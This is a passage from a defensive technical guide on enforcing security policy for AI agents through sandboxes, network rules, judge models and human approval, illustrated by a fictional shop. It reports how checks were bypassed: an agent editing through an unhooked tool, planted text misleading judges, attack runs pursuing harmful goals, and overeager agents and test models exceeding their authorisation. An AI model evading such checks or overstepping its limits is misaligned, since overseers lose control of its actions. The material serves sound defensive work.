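But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. The chance that A is sensitive and the tool fails could then be as high as 0.1. If this never happens when B is also sensitive, the risk reaches 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A policy that blocks transfers at a risk of 0.3 would allow this one under the first calculation and stop it under the second.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared their method with fixed cut-offs, which turn each probability into yes or no at the start. In runs of shell commands with a risk limit of 50%, the cut-offs caught 70.2% of the runs that exceeded the limit, and the new method caught all of them. Neither blocked any run below the limit. A check took about 0.2 seconds on average. However, they generated the probabilities at random and judged the answers against an exact calculation of the worst case, so the test shows that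 the method calculates risk well but not how many real leaks it would stop.

This method brings back label explosion in another form. Suppose the assistant draws on 50 documents, each with a 2% chance of containing a secret. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one document contains a secret is about 64%. If we don't know how they are related, the worst case is 50 × 2% = 100%, and the policy blocks the email. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the classifier or redaction tool fails, which is hard to justify for text that a stranger wrote.

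### Where the labels stop

Every method here works only when it can observe the data moving. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a program can bypass FORGE by opening its own network connection. The support assistant's channels are easy to list because it has five tools and cannot run programs. The shop's coding agent, however, can write a customer record to a file with one script and upload the file with another. Labels on messages and tool calls may not follow the record between the two scripts, so a system called Tether also tracks data through files and processes.

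## Enforcing policy on programs and network connections

The shop's coding agent has a tool called `run_command`, which passes text to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The agent can use it to search the code, install packages, run tests and start programs it has just written. A rule on tool calls can allow or refuse a call to `run_command`, but it doesn't apply when a program started by the tool opens a file or a network connection, because that isn't a tool call. To control such programs, the shop also has to enforce its policy in the operating system or on the network.

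### Five places for a check

Suppose the developers keep customer records in `customers.csv` to test the assistant on realistic data. The coding agent may read the file but must not send it to anyone. The shop could enforce this rule in five places, with different information available at each.

| Place | What a rule there can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The conversation, the tool's name and its arguments | Tools that nobody connected to the check, and whatever a program does after it starts |
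| A tool gateway | The caller's identity, the tool and the arguments | Local tools such as `run_command` |
| The service itself, such as a database | The actual operation and current permissions, whichever tool sent the request | What the agent does with the data afterwards |
| An operating-system sandbox | Which program opens which file or connection | The purpose of the task, and what a remote service does with a request |
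| A network proxy | The destination, and the content if the proxy decrypts it | Changes to local files, and usually where the content came from |

A check in the agent's own software has the most information about the task, but it covers only the tools connected to it. A sandbox covers every program the agent starts, but it can't distinguish a refund of 45 euros from one of 900, because both are encrypted messages to the same server. The refund limit therefore belongs at the gateway or the refund server, and the rule on `customers.csv` belongs in the sandbox and the proxy.

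InfoQ reports that the Model Context Protocol's specification of 28 July 2026 requires calls to remote tools to include the method and the tool's name in headers. Headers are lines of metadata that come before the body of a web request, so an ordinary web gateway can block `run_report` without reading the body. The name isn't enough to enforce the refund rule, which also depends on the amount and the customer. The gateway can't block `run_command` this way either, because that tool runs on the agent's own machine and sends no such request.

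### The edit that bypassed its check

DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* shows that a check attached to one tool can easily miss edits made with another. Its author, Markus Eisele, asked a coding agent, Bob Shell, to change one function of a small web application and its test. To keep the agent away from the application's configuration file, Eisele wrote a hook, a small program that runs before a tool and can block it, and attached it to the tool `write_file`. The agent made the requested edits and the test passed, but it used another tool, `apply_diff`, so the hook never ran.

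Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools. On the next attempt, the hook blocked an edit it should have allowed because it couldn't find the tool's arguments in the documented location. A wrongly blocked edit is easy to notice, but a hook that never runs looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong, so Eisele discovered the gap only by looking through the tool calls.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a link inside a permitted folder could lead to the configuration file. The improved hook therefore follows any link before it checks the edited file's location. It still does not check shell commands.

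Attaching the hook to a shell tool would not have closed the gap. Every command has the same tool name, so a rule on the name can only allow all commands or none. A rule on the text does a little better. The shop could refuse any command that contains `customers.csv`, but the agent might run this one:

```
python3 tests/check_totals.py
```

The command doesn't show whether the script opens the file. That depends on the script's code, which the agent may have just written, and the script may work out file names and network addresses only as it runs. A search through the whole folder would also read the file without naming it. An agent can do any of this without bad intent, since test scripts routinely read test data.

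A monitor can't reliably predict a command's effects from its text, but if it runs the command to find out, the program may change files or send data before the monitor can stop it (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, *Tether*, 2026).

### Fixed limits in OpenShell

The shop can limit what any program can reach, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. NVIDIA offers this in OpenShell, an open-source runtime that isolates agents through the operating system's kernel. OpenShell takes its rules from a policy written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. A supervisor inside each sandbox starts the agent as a restricted process and enforces the rules where it can check which program is running, which files and connections the program opens, and which credentials it uses. A separate control server delivers the policy, so the people who write the rules don't have to trust the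 agent to apply them.

Network access is denied by default. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026), every outbound connection must match a rule that specifies both the destination and the program making the connection. In one example, `pip`, which installs Python packages, may reach the package index PyPI, and the coding agent `claude` may reach GitHub's API, but neither program may reach the other's destination.

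NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026) describes a proxy inside the sandbox that intercepts every outbound connection and checks it with the policy engine. If the proxy also decrypts the traffic, a rule can restrict a program to certain kinds of request and certain paths on a permitted site. The shop could use such a rule to let its agent read the bug reports in one GitHub project without letting it post there. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, which covers the related product NemoClaw, OpenShell holds requests to unlisted destinations and prompts an operator to approve or deny them.

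These limits apply regardless of how the agent words a command. If no rule lets Python scripts reach a stranger's server, `check_totals.py` can't send the customer records there. But a rule on programs has to be narrow to be useful, because if the shop lets the Python interpreter reach a site, every script it runs can reach that site too.

The rules also don't distinguish one piece of data from another. Suppose the shop lets `git` connect to GitHub so the agent can publish code. The same permission lets `git` publish `customers.csv`. The shop could bar the agent from reading the file, and should do so for passwords and payroll data. But if the tests need the file, the policy has to take account of what the agent has done with it.

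### Shared history in Strands Box

AWS released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, in October 2026. It combines operating-system confinement of the agent with rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). Four checkpoints handle the agent's shell commands, Python code, calls to Model Context Protocol servers and network traffic. Each checkpoint submits actions to an engine for Dogwood, AWS's language for temporal policies, and the engine blocks any action that no rule permits.

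All four checkpoints write to one shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read anything in a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Another of AWS's examples allows `git push`, the command that publishes code, only after the tests have passed. A third limits an agent to three Slack messages in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait and try again.

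Strands Box can also keep passwords and keys away from the agent. For each configured service, the agent holds only a placeholder, and the network checkpoint replaces it with the real key as the request leaves.

If the shop lists `customers.csv` as directly accessible in the sandbox's configuration, the operating system enforces the grant, but reads of the file don't reach the policy engine or the history. The rule against web requests after reading customer data would then never apply. For the rule to work, the shop has to leave the file off that list and let the agent reach it through the two interpreters.

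Those interpreters also add risk. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, acknowledges that users have to trust more code in Strands Box than in simpler sandboxes, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy. The sandbox is still a developer preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips, though AWS plans a Linux version. Sistla and colleagues add that Strands Box's built-in shell and Python don't support arbitrary Linux programs, which rules out many ordinary development tasks.

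Strands Agents, AWS's software kit for building agents (also called Strands), gives an agent a sandbox to use instead of running the whole agent in one. The agent's main process stays on the host, and only its commands, code and file operations run in the sandbox. This keeps the hooks and the conversation out of reach of code the model writes. But any tool that runs in the main process is outside the sandbox and needs its own check.

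### Following data through files with Tether

Like the rule on the thermostat memo, the shop's rule on customer data is too broad, because it would also block the upload of a harmless test report. Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and three other institutions released in November 2026, instead puts labels on individual files. It handles each command in the following steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The program can read the existing files, but its changes go to a temporary directory.
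2. A tracing program records the system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.
3. If the program tries to send something out, a local proxy holds the request.
4. Tether translates the system calls so far into simple actions, such as read, copy and upload. There are eleven kinds.
5. The policy engine checks each action against the rules and updates the labels on the files.
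6. Tether releases or drops any held request. At the end, it applies the file changes to the real system if the policy allowed every action, and discards them otherwise.

Tether can hold file changes until a command finishes, but it can't hold a web request that long, because the program may need the reply to continue. If a command sends a permitted request and then attempts a forbidden edit, Tether can discard the edit, but the request has already been sent.

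Sistla and colleagues illustrate the method with a company whose server inventory is in `servers.csv`. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload a status report, `report.txt`, to GitHub, but it must not upload the inventory. At the start, the inventory has the label "sensitive" and every other file is "public". A simplified rule allows uploads only of public files. The agent then proposes three commands:

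| Command | Action that Tether infers | Label on `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Upload a public file | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Copy a sensitive file | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `report.txt` again | Upload a sensitive file | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so OpenShell's fixed rules would have to treat them the same way. Tether refuses the second upload because the file's label has changed, and would refuse it even if the agent had first copied the inventory through several temporary files. It would still allow the agent to upload a different report that never contained the inventory.

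System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with them. If a script reads `servers.csv` and then writes only today's date to a new file, Tether still labels the new file sensitive.

Copying the inventory to another file also differs from reading it into the conversation, because the model doesn't receive the contents. If the agent instead prints the inventory on its screen, the text enters the model's context, and Tether marks the whole context as sensitive. The fuller version of the rule then blocks uploads to unapproved hosts, even of public files, since the model could have influenced any of them. Labels can therefore still accumulate in Tether, but only from data that the agent reads.

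Sistla and colleagues used a policy with 24 rules in their tests. They proved in Lean that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can break any of seven guarantees. Two of these are that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs assume that step 4 translates the system calls correctly. To test that assumption, they generated workflows with known results and compared those results with what Tether inferred. They also had an agent try to bypass the system, and fixed the gaps it exposed.

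### How well Tether worked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of system administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of software engineering tasks in simulated production systems. In the attack runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its ordinary task. The researchers set each task's labels and permitted addresses from the description of the ordinary task, without using information about the attack.

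Tether was compared with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a judge model reviews proposed actions. Auto Mode was run once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
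| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 attack runs. Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of them by default and 89.2% with the policy. It didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour the command line doesn't reveal. Even when given a list of permitted addresses, it sometimes allowed requests to others. On LinuxArena, however, the judge with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked about a third as many harmless runs as Tether. A company whose work is similar and mostly harmless might reasonably prefer the judge.

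Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 edited protected system files when the task hadn't requested it, for example while installing a package. Another 7 contacted an outside address that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct and suggest Tether could ask the user instead. The other 17 were real errors, in which a broad search had opened every file in a folder, including secret ones, and Tether had to assume the agent had read them all.

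A company should expect worse results than the test produced, for several reasons. The test included only runs in which Tether could trace every action. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so a policy for unfamiliar work would probably block more harmless runs at first. And the prototype can decrypt secure web traffic only for simulated sites. However, the test may overstate how often the policy keeps an agent from finishing its task, because a recorded agent can't react to a refusal. A live agent might leave the protected file alone and finish the task.

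Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the coding agent's runs contains an attack, and Tether performs as it did on the two benchmarks together, where it blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it would stop 10 attacks and about

9,990 × 0.047 ≈ 470

harmless runs. A developer who reviewed every stopped run would find 47 false alarms for each real attack.

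### What Tether can't trace

Sistla and colleagues left three kinds of action out of the main test: programs that keep running in the background, database queries, and attacks that depend on the meaning of text. The last group includes malicious code that an agent writes into a file it may edit. Tether treats this as an ordinary permitted write, but the code can do harm later. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs fall into this last group, which no formal rule could handle, so a person or another model has to read the content.

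Tether can detect when a program starts in the background or connects to a database, but it can't follow the data any further. A stricter policy that blocks both would intercept a further 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. The policy blocks this activity whether or not it is harmful, so these interceptions are not detected attacks. An agent that repairs database software could hardly work under such a policy.

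The shop can't use Tether to follow a customer's record through a database, but it can cover part of this gap by having the database limit which rows and columns the coding agent's account may read. If the account can read only invented test records, it matters much less where the agent copies them.

### Lessons for network access

In several incidents in 2026, AI models crossed a stated boundary that the network did not enforce. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models under test reached real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

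The network rules have to work whatever the model believes about its surroundings. Telling a model that they are simulated may even make it less careful, since it has less reason to leave a target alone if it believes the target is fake.

Default deny makes configuration errors easier to find. If someone forgets to allow a site that a test needs, the test fails and the developer notices, whereas if the network is open by default, someone can forget to block a site without any test failing. The developer can also test the boundary before each run with a script in the sandbox that tries to reach an outside address that should be blocked, and cancels the run if it succeeds. A firewall outside the machine should enforce the same limits, so that one wrong setting in the sandbox doesn't give the model access to the whole internet.

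OpenAI went further after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That helps end an incident, but an agent can send a lot of data in 35 seconds, so a halt order can't replace a check on each connection.

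The shop can apply the same rule to its coding agent if it keeps an internal copy of the packages and documentation the agent needs. It can't apply the rule to the support assistant, which has to email customers. Instead, the shop can set its mail server to accept messages only from its own `send_email` service, which applies the rules on recipients. The assistant's machine needs no other route out for email.

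A list of permitted destinations doesn't limit what the agent can do at each one. CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* reports NVIDIA's claim that OpenShell could have stopped a hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Under default deny, that would certainly be true of a sandbox whose policy didn't list Hugging Face. But AI developers download models and data sets from Hugging Face every day, so research teams would often have good reason to list it. The protection would then depend on narrower rules about which requests the agent may send there. Even a rule that allows only downloads can let a little data leak, because a program can include data in the address it requests.

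If the shop uses a model hosted on a provider's servers, the list must also include the provider, and every prompt leaves the shop's network through that connection. Web searches that the provider runs itself bypass both the shop's proxy and its checks on tool calls.

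## Using judge models and human approval for unclear cases

The shop's mail server checks a message's recipients but not the promises in it. The shop also has a rule for its clerks: "Do not offer compensation beyond what the complaint justifies." Suppose a customer complains that a 90-euro toaster arrived with a scratch on its underside, and the assistant proposes to refund all 90 euros. The customer is on the open ticket and the amount is below every limit, so the Cedar rule permits the refund. A person or a model has to read the complaint to notice that the refund is too generous.

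### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model is a second language model that reviews a proposed call before it runs. The software gives it the rule, the relevant parts of the conversation and the call:

```json
{
  "rule": "Do not offer compensation beyond what the complaint justifies.",
  "user_request": "Please sort out ticket t-5020.",
  "ticket_text": "The toaster works, but it has a scratch underneath.",
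  "order": { "item": "toaster", "price_eur": 90 },
  "proposed_call": { "tool": "issue_refund",
                     "customer": "c-551", "amount_eur": 90 }
}
```

The judge might return this:

```json
{ "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "Full refund for a cosmetic scratch on a working toaster" }
```

The enforcement point blocks the refund and passes the reason to the assistant, which may then propose refunding 10 euros instead. The rule is still written in ordinary language, as it would be in a system prompt, but the assistant can't run the call after a denial.

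### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers this kind of check in preview. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, an administrator writes rules in plain English for one tool or for all of an agent's tools. When the agent's model proposes a call, a gateway sends it to a policy engine, along with the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of tools and the rules. A language model in the policy engine applies the rules without translating them into a policy language.

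The engine checks the call against the rules, so a rule against automated refunds above $75 blocks a refund of $89. It also checks the call against what the user asked for, which it does by default and without needing any rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to company addresses. An email to the company's controller is allowed, but an email to an outside investor breaks the rule. In another case, a document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, and the engine blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

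Google Cloud's *Best practices* warns that rules with words such as "reasonable" work poorly and recommends exact limits instead. The shop's phrase "what the complaint justifies" is just as vague, but Cedar can already enforce an exact limit without a judge. A better rule for the judge would be "For damage that doesn't affect use, refund at most 20% of the price." The judge would still have to decide whether the damage affects use, but the limit would be fixed.

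The same guide shows a judge accepting a claim it can't verify. One rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. When the user writes that a named manager has approved the campaign, the engine finds this statement in the conversation and allows the call. At the shop, Ada could get past such a rule by typing one sentence. The decision point should instead look for a record that only the supervisor can create.

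Judging also uses tokens. A sample log in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows 1,859 tokens used to judge one refund. At that rate, judging all 8,000 of the shop's daily calls would use about 15 million tokens a day. The engine doesn't support streamed model responses, so the shop would also have to turn streaming off.

### Auto Mode and Auto-review

The makers of two coding agents have published error rates for their judges. One of these judges is Auto Mode, which Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. As of 12 November 2026, it is the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

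Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules let through file reads and edits inside the project folder, while most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a judge model. The judge first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. This second stage cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 8,000 harmless calls a day, that would mean 32 wrong refusals instead of 680. But it also raised the share of "overeager" actions that got through, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, from 6.6% to 17%.

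The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't justify its calls to the judge, and text planted in a file doesn't reach the judge directly.

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, and its judge, Auto-review, considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this judge sees tool results. That gives it more facts than Anthropic's judge but also exposes it more to planted text.

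The next table adds results from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and from an outside stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Judge | Test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Mode | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Auto Mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | | Anthropic |
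| Auto Mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | | Anthropic |
| Auto Mode, later version | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% | | Anthropic |
| Auto Mode | 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% | besthub.dev |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | | Trębacz and colleagues |
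| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three attack types | 0.7% | | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% comes from so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% rises to 9.8% if the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those missed actions too minor to block.

The ambiguous tasks left unclear how much the user had authorised, and Anthropic also found most of its judge's mistakes in cases like these. The judge usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Ada's "please sort out ticket t-5020" is just as open to interpretation.

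### The case for and against judges

A judge model can consider facts that aren't recorded in structured fields, and a compliance officer can change its rules without waiting for a developer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges respond to permission by showing each one the same action with and without valid permission, for instance before and after someone had withdrawn the right to act for another person. A judge that always approved or always refused would get half the cases wrong. Two of the eight judges, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 right. Nemotron received the same policy as Qwen3.5-27B but allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

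Verdicts can also change between runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model classify the same tools ten times by what they do. Each of the ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the ten difficult ones varied. The shop would use a judge mainly for difficult cases, where verdicts are most likely to vary.

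Some refusals happen because the judge model fails to give a usable verdict. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured answer with evidence, it gave no usable verdict in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The software blocked all of these, so counting only stopped attacks would have made the judge seem better than it was. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every verdict usable, though some were still wrong. The shop should log unusable answers separately from denials.

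Planted text is harder to handle. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. Auto Mode's defence is to hide tool results from the judge, but that wouldn't work for the shop's compensation rule, because the judge has to read the complaint, which is a tool result. The shop could limit the damage by asking the judge only to choose a category, such as "cosmetic" or "doesn't work", and using a fixed table to set the maximum refund for each. A planted instruction could still change the category, but the refund couldn't exceed the maximum for the category chosen.

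### Fixed limits that a judge can only narrow

The safest way to combine the two is to check the fixed rules first and send only the permitted calls to the judge. If *F* is the set of calls that the fixed rules allow and *J* the set that the judge approves, then

*P*(allowed) = *F* ∩ *J*

Even if an attacker persuades the judge to approve everything, the result is only *F*. At the shop, that means a refund of at most 100 euros to the customer on the open ticket.

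Google Cloud describes its judge as an addition to access permissions that does not override them. Auto Mode is similar in that its fixed rules run before the judge, but any command that a narrow rule allows skips the judge. Anthropic suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the judge checking them.

Auto-review, by contrast, replaces the person who would otherwise approve exceptions to the sandbox. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", but approved commands run beyond the sandbox's normal limits, so a mistaken approval can let an agent exceed them. A limit that must always hold, such as the ban on uploading `customers.csv`, should therefore be enforced somewhere the judge can't grant exceptions, for example in a firewall outside the machine.

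Each extra check can also block legitimate work. On 1,215 requests taken from formal access policies, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. Jing and colleagues then required GPT-OSS Safeguard to agree as well, which stopped the wrong approval but rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed. A policy engine gets all of these requests right, so rules that code can express don't need a judge.

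### What the approver needs to see

With an "ask" verdict, the enforcement point holds the call until a person approves or refuses it, and refuses it if nobody answers in time. Ada can confirm that she wanted an email to the courier, but a refund above 50 euros needs a supervisor. Like a judge's verdict, approval should only narrow what the fixed rules allow. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, requires a call to both pass the ordinary rules and have an approval. A supervisor therefore couldn't approve a 150-euro refund through the assistant, because the fixed rules forbid it.

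A prompt that shows only the next step can hide the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

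Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
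| The same facts, with the overall effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Even with the best prompt, people approved 24.2% of the forbidden actions, and the further drop from 32.5% could be chance.

Most approval prompts in production show much less, just a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files contributed to 31 of 290 reported file problems with agents. The shop's prompt for an email should show the full text, every recipient and the source of any attachment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether the action can be undone.

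### Binding the approval to the exact call

An accurate approval prompt is of little use if a different call runs afterwards. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this with European rules for online payments, under which a confirmation code is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw. They audited ten systems for running agents and could check eight for this problem. In four of those eight, the call could change after approval.

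To prevent this for an 80-euro refund, the shop's software could follow these steps:

1. It writes the call in a standard form, with the tool, customer, amount and ticket, and computes a digest. This is a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
2. It builds the supervisor's prompt from the stored call. If the assistant adds an explanation, the prompt marks it as unverified.
3. When the supervisor approves, it saves the approval with the digest, an expiry time and a unique number.
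4. Just before execution, it computes the digest again. It runs the call only if the digest matches and nobody has used the approval.

If the model changes 80 euros to 90, the digests differ and the refund fails. For an email, the digest must cover the contents of each attachment, because a file can change while its name stays the same. *Agenra* treats an approval as used even if the tool fails. The supervisor then gets another prompt, but this avoids paying twice when a payment went through and only the confirmation was lost.

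The second step matters as much as the digest. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to email a report to the user's boss also blind-copied a stranger. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, but refused it when they saw a card built from the actual call. Across all the attacks, such cards raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The study included no human approvers, who may do worse.

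### How often people approve without reading

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to check plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

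Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of them. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, but neither point explains why the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

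Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45% of forbidden actions even with the shortest prompt. They made only 12 decisions, and half of the actions were forbidden, which probably kept them alert. A supervisor at the shop might see only one bad refund in a hundred.

Some people read an approval prompt and still allow an action that goes beyond the task. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. They approved 88% of the calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts about the user's trip. A difference this large suggests that many of them read the prompts and didn't mind the call.

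Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later. If the shop let Ada write her own rules, she might do the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit, so software shouldn't treat it as a request for permanent permission.

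A misled agent can also exploit an approver's fatigue by asking again and again. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven systems for a limit on the number of requests in a run, and none had one. The shop could merge duplicate requests and block further ones after two refusals.

### What the prompts cost in a day

Ada's assistant makes about 200 calls a day. Yan's participants needed about 8 seconds per prompt when they had to approve everything, and the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds. If Ada had to approve every call, she would spend

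200 × 8 s = 1,600 s ≈ 27 minutes

or

200 × 33 s = 6,600 s = 110 minutes.

She has time for the first, but she would probably miss a lot at that speed. The second would take almost a quarter of an eight-hour day.

If fixed rules and a judge settle most calls instead, each clerk might approve two emails to outside companies a day, while supervisors approve three refunds per clerk. Ada would then spend about a minute a day on prompts. With forty clerks, the supervisors would get 120 prompts a day, or 66 minutes of work. One supervisor handling them all would go far beyond the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, but three supervisors would get 40 each.

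### Choosing between a rule, a judge and a person

The choice depends on whether the shop can undo the action, how much a mistake costs and how often the action occurs. A fixed rule comes first in every row below. The daily volumes are invented.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Times a day | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft note on the ticket | Yes | Very low | 2,000 | Fixed rule |
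| Refund up to 50 euros | Rarely | Up to 50 euros | 800 | Fixed rule, then judge |
| Refund between 50 and 100 euros | Rarely | Up to 100 euros | 120 | Fixed rule, then supervisor |
| Reply to the customer on the ticket | No | An unjustified promise | 2,000 | Fixed rule on the recipient, then judge |
| Email an outside company | No | A leak of one customer's data | 80 | Fixed rule on attachments, then clerk |
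| Export the whole customer table | No | A leak of all customers' data | 0 | Fixed rule that forbids it |

The replies are the hardest case, because the shop can't take them back once they're sent and there are too many for a person to read. The shop could hold each reply for ten minutes before sending it, which would leave time to cancel it. The judge would release ordinary replies when the ten minutes were up and pass any that mention money to a clerk, who could still cancel them.

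## Testing a policy, changing it and showing that it works

The shop now has Cedar rules, temporal rules, a judge and approval prompts, and a mistake in any of them could lose the shop money or block legitimate work. A safe order is to write down what must never happen, draft the rules, analyse them, replay old tickets and staged attacks, and then run the rules in a log-only mode that blocks nothing. After that, the shop can enforce the rules and keep reviewing what they do.

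### Stating what must never happen

The first step is to write down, without code, what the assistant must never do. For example, the shop might write that the assistant never refunds more than 100 euros in one call and never pays anyone except the customer on the open ticket. The shop should also write down what must stay possible, such as a refund of up to 100 euros to that customer when the clerk's region and limit allow it, because otherwise a policy that refuses every refund would pass.

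Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, call these two kinds of statement ceilings and floors. A ceiling limits what a policy may allow, and a floor is what it has to allow. If *P* is the set of requests that the policy allows, *F* the floor and *C* the ceiling, the policy passes when

*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*

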